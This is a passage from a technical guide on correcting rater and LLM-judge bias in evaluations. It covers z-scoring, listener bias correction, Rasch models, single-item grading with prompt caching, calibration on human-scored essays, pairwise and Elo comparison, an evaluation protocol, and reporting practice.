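|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 2 | B | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |

Converting the ratings to z-scores within each set removes System A's two-point lead. It also gives opposite z-scores to two outputs that both deserved a 3, because one was the worst in its set and the other the best.

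Smaller imbalances do less damage. Let a share *p* of rater 1's items come from system A and the rest from B, with the shares reversed for rater 2. If each rater scores the same number of items, subtracting the rater's mean preserves a share 4*p*(1 − *p*) of the true difference between the systems:

| Rater 1's share from system A | True difference preserved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 96% |
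| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 36% |
| 100% | 0% |

For *ELQA*, a collection of questions and answers about English, raters scored five answers to each question, three from systems and two from human posts. Every rater saw the same mix, so z-scores could remove differences in generosity between raters without favouring a system. The risk of favouring a system is higher with WMT's random documents. WMT's organisers sometimes calculated the mean for each set instead of for each annotator, and a single set is more likely to be unbalanced than everything one annotator scored.

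Standardising cannot undo a context effect either. If rater 2 had adjusted to the weak outputs and given them a 3, a 4 and a 5, the two-point difference would have been missing from the raw ratings.

### Correcting each rater against the others

A safer method compares raters on the same items. Akrami and Gamper (2022), in *Speech MOS Multi-Task Learning and Rater Bias Correction*, estimate the bias of listener *j* as

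*b<sub>j</sub>* = average of (*r<sub>sj</sub>* − *M<sub>sj</sub>*),

where *r<sub>sj</sub>* is the listener's rating of recording *s* and *M<sub>sj</sub>* is the average rating from the other listeners. They then subtract *b<sub>j</sub>* from all of that listener's ratings. A listener who happened to hear bad recordings keeps her low scores, because other people also rated those recordings low. A second version fits a straight line for each listener, which can also correct someone who uses only part of the scale or too many extreme scores.

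Akrami and Gamper tested both versions on 29,294 recordings with at least ten ratings each. They estimated each listener's bias using four other people's ratings, then compared the corrected ratings with the average from at least five more people. Both versions brought most listeners' ratings closer to that average.

They also checked how well an automatic model's predictions matched the ratings before and after correction:

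| Ratings | Correlation with predictions | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.770 | 0.59 |
| Bias subtracted | 0.800 | 0.53 |
| Straight line fitted | 0.798 | 0.39 |

The straight line reduced the error much more but did not improve the correlation further. The lower error could be a side effect of the fitting. The best-fitting line for an inconsistent listener is shallow, so it pulls her ratings towards the average, where they are easier to predict. Akrami and Gamper describe these results as preliminary.

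A shift that all listeners share cancels out of *r<sub>sj</sub>* − *M<sub>sj</sub>*, so the correction does not raise the low scores in a test with only excellent voices. If each listener hears a different mix of recordings, the method may remove part of the resulting context effect, because it treats a listener who gives high scores after hearing mostly bad recordings as lenient. Akrami and Gamper mention a separate standard, ITU-T Recommendation P.1401, for differences between whole experiments.

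### Models of rater severity

Educational testers use many-facet Rasch models to estimate the quality of the work and the severity of the raters together. Sunkavalli used one for the essay scores from 12 LLM judges:

log(*P<sub>k</sub>* / *P*<sub>*k*−1</sub>) = *θ* − *α* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ<sub>k</sub>*.

The left side is the log-odds that a judge gives score *k* rather than the score just below it. On the right, *θ* is the quality of the essay, *α* the severity of the judge, *δ* the difficulty of the competency and *ρ* the effect of the repetition (each judge scored each essay several times). The last term, *τ<sub>k</sub>*, is the difficulty of the step up to score *k*.

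The judges' severities spanned 2.72 units. An essay with an even chance of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores from the most severe judge would have a 94% chance with the most lenient judge. The model can separate severity from quality even if raters see different sets of essays, as long as the sets overlap enough.

The formula depends only on the difference between *θ* and *α*, so adding the same amount to every quality and every severity changes no prediction. The analyst therefore has to fix a zero point, and Sunkavalli set the severity of the human scores to zero. If a set of excellent essays made every rater stricter, including the humans, the model's quality estimates would be lower, because the data would look the same as if the essays were worse.

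An analyst can add a term for context, but estimating it requires the same items to be rated in more than one context. A single term per context would also miss distortions like those in Zieliński's tests, which mainly affected the middle of the range. Xie and Alanwar note that existing Rasch models for LLM judges include raters and items but not batch composition.

### One item per prompt

An evaluator using an LLM judge can keep the other items out of the prompt by rating each item separately. This used to be expensive because every prompt repeats the instructions, but many providers now cache the processed instructions and charge a fraction of the normal price to reuse them.

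Let *S* be the length of the shared instructions in tokens, *L* the length of an item, *k* the number of items in a batch and *c* the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. Xie and Alanwar give the input cost per item, to which the table adds an example with *S* = 2,000, *L* = 200, *k* = 25 and *c* = 0.1:

| Method | Cost per item | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One item, no cache | *S* + *L* | 2,200 |
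| One item, cached instructions | *cS* + *L* | 400 |
| Batch, no cache | *S*/*k* + *L* | 280 |
| Batch, cached instructions | *cS*/*k* + *L* | 208 |

Single-item grading costs nearly twice as much as a cached batch in this example, compared with more than ten times as much without the cache. Cached single-item grading is cheaper than an uncached batch when *c* is below 1/*k*, which is 4% here. The formulas leave out output tokens and the one-off cost of filling the cache. On an evaluator's own servers, reusing the instructions costs almost nothing.

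Caching works only if all the shared text comes before the item. Commercial providers also cache only instructions of at least 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model, so a short rubric may not be cached.

Grading a cached batch in nine different orders would use 9 × 208 = 1,872 tokens per item, over four times as many as grading each item alone. Majority votes over nine orders still left more than half of the original flips. Another option is to change the model's attention so that each item and its verdict can draw only on the instructions and that item, which requires control over how the model runs.

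Single-item grading does nothing about the judge's severity, its favourite digits or its reading of the rubric.

### What human-scored essays can correct

In a 2026 audit, Sunkavalli tested how much of a judge's error an evaluator can fix with human scores. The main data were the 977 Brazilian essays, which every judge scored three times.

Repeating the same call made the scores stable but not accurate. For nine of the 12 judges, a single score was already consistent by the usual standard, and the other three needed two calls. Across all the data, random variation between repeated calls had a standard deviation of about 43 points, which averaging three calls reduces to 25. Averaging does not change a judge's overall severity or the judges' disagreements about particular essays, which had a standard deviation of 59 points. On three of four sets of English essays, even the best judge was further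 from the human scores than two trained raters were from each other.

Calibration on human-scored essays helped more. The table shows the typical error on other essays, averaged over the judges:

| Calibration | Human-scored essays | Typical error (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the average difference | 10 | 167 |
| Subtract the average difference | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the average difference | 100 | 160 |
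| Fit a straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Match percentiles | 100 | 178 |

With the simplest method, using 30 essays gave over 90% of the improvement from using 100. Percentile matching did worse because it overfit the small sample. The difference between the straight-line correction and simple subtraction could be due to chance.

The remaining error is large. Part of it comes from errors in the human scores, and part from real disagreement about individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, calibration cut the share of essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed from 56% to 10%, but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make such decisions without human help.

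Evaluators also have to repeat the calibration when the judge changes. Calibrating each version on 100 essays reduced the 133-point drop (13% of the scale) between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to almost zero on average, and to within 13 points of zero in 95% of simulated cases. Sunkavalli proposes detecting such shifts by scoring a fixed set of essays with both versions. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts with at least 86% probability. The smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

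A correction calibrated on one format, such as single items, may not work for another, such as batches. When Sunkavalli asked for a single overall score instead of five separate ones, some judges became stricter and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores.

### Comparison instead of scoring

In pairwise comparison, a rater never has to decide what a 4 means. The Bradley–Terry model turns the choices into a common scale by assuming that output A beats output B with probability

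1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*θ*<sub>A</sub> − *θ*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

Adding 10 to every *θ* leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so the evaluator cannot tell from the choices whether the outputs are all good or all terrible. To recover an absolute level, the evaluator can include outputs that experts consider barely acceptable and check which of the others beat them.

Best-worst scaling collects more information per judgment. The rater sees several outputs, often four, and picks the best and the worst. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D, which settles five of the six pairs. The usual score is

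(times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown.

This score depends on which other outputs an output is compared with. An output that is best in half of its groups and never worst scores 0.5. Against stronger outputs, it might never be best and be worst in half of its groups, which would give it a score of −0.5. Random grouping ensures that all outputs within a study face similar competition, but it doesn't make scores comparable between studies. Simple win rates have the same problem.

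A Bradley–Terry model can account for the strength of each opponent, but only if the preferences fit a single scale. Research cited in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) found that LLM judges sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Judges may also favour an answer because of its position, so each pair should appear in both orders.

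### Better ordering or better placement?

Comparison may seem more accurate than scoring only because it spreads the results more evenly. In October 2026, Huang and Zhou tested whether this was the reason, using papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. GPT-4o-mini read each paper's title and abstract. In direct rating, it scored each paper from 1 to 10. In comparison, it chose the better of two papers, and the researchers used its choices to calculate chess-style Elo ratings. A paper rated 200 points above another should win 76% of the time, and more surprising results change both ratings more. The researchers then rescaled the ratings to run from 1 to 10.

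Papers with an average human score of 6 or more counted as accepted. The table compares the two methods, using Cohen's kappa for agreement on accepting or rejecting (0 means no better than chance):

| Test | Direct rating | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 232 papers: rank correlation with human scores | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 232 papers, cut-off of 6: share of weak papers rejected | 4.3% | 66.4% |
| All 11,513 papers, cut-off of 6: kappa | 0.004 | 0.076 |
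| All 11,513 papers, adjusted cut-offs: kappa | 0.112 | 0.079 |

Direct rating and Elo ordered the smaller sample about equally well, but direct rating scored 97% of those papers between 6 and 8, so almost all passed. For the last row, Huang and Zhou set each method's cut-off to reject 59.5% of papers, the true share. Direct rating then did better than Elo, with about a quarter as many calls per paper. Elo's advantage had come from where its scores fell on the scale, which was partly a result of stretching them over the full range.

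Direct rating also ordered the papers better when both methods used the same number of calls. Averaging five direct ratings raised its rank correlation on the smaller sample from 0.40 to 0.48. Repetition helped here because GPT-4o-mini was much less consistent than Sunkavalli's judges and gave many papers the same score. The average is still too high, so the cut-off needs adjusting.

These results do not rule out a better comparative method. Elo ratings depend on the order of the results, and a Bradley–Terry model would avoid that. The best method also differed among the three models tested. Adjusting the cut-off requires an estimate of the true share of rejections, and even then, neither method was right more often than a rule that rejects every paper.

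Huang and Zhou also showed the model three similar papers with known scores, which gave a lower correlation of 0.37. They chose only papers on which all reviewers agreed, and none of these scored above 8. They suspect this narrow range was the main reason for the low correlation.

### A short protocol

1. Decide whether the evaluation needs a ranking, a pass mark or a comparison over time. Comparisons can be enough for a ranking, while the other uses need outputs of known quality.
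2. Fix the items, rubric and scale in advance. Give every human rater the same mix and the same practice items, in separate random orders or a balanced arrangement such as a Williams design. Give an LLM judge one item per prompt.
3. Include unlabelled linking items from the whole range of quality, and keep them for later studies.
4. For an LLM judge, collect human scores for 30 to 100 outputs like those it will grade. Fit a simple correction and test it on further human-scored outputs, especially near the cut-off.
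5. Rate some outputs again in a deliberately different context. Repeat others with nothing changed, so that ordinary inconsistency does not look like a context effect.
6. Score the linking items again whenever the model, prompt or batch size changes.

The fifth step goes further than ordinary replication. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) proposes judging an evaluation method by how reliably it ranks systems in the same order when repeated. That is a good test of whether there are enough ratings, but it can miss a bias caused by the mix of items, because the bias will recur in every repetition that uses the same mix.

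### What to report

Readers need to know how the evaluator chose the items, how their quality was distributed, and which rater saw which items in what order. They also need the exact rubric, including the numbers, labels and any examples. For an LLM judge, they also need the model version, sampling settings, batch size and number of repeated calls. If the evaluator corrected the scores, he or she should report the raw averages alongside the corrected ones and explain which items determined the correction.

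A reliability coefficient alone is a poor measure of a judge because it also depends on how much the rated items differ in quality. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points. KR-20, a common measure of internal consistency, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so even a perfect judge would have seemed mediocre. In simulations with the judge's real error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. Kappa also varies with the sample. For the same Elo method and cut-off, Huang and Zhou found a kappa of 0.267 on the 232 papers, chosen to cover the whole range of scores, and 0.076 on all submissions.

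Evaluators should therefore report the spread of quality next to any such figure, and give error rates in both directions. Zhu's judge credited answers with 10.4% of the points they had missed but overlooked only 0.1% of the points they had made. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so breaking the errors down by point also showed which points to rewrite.
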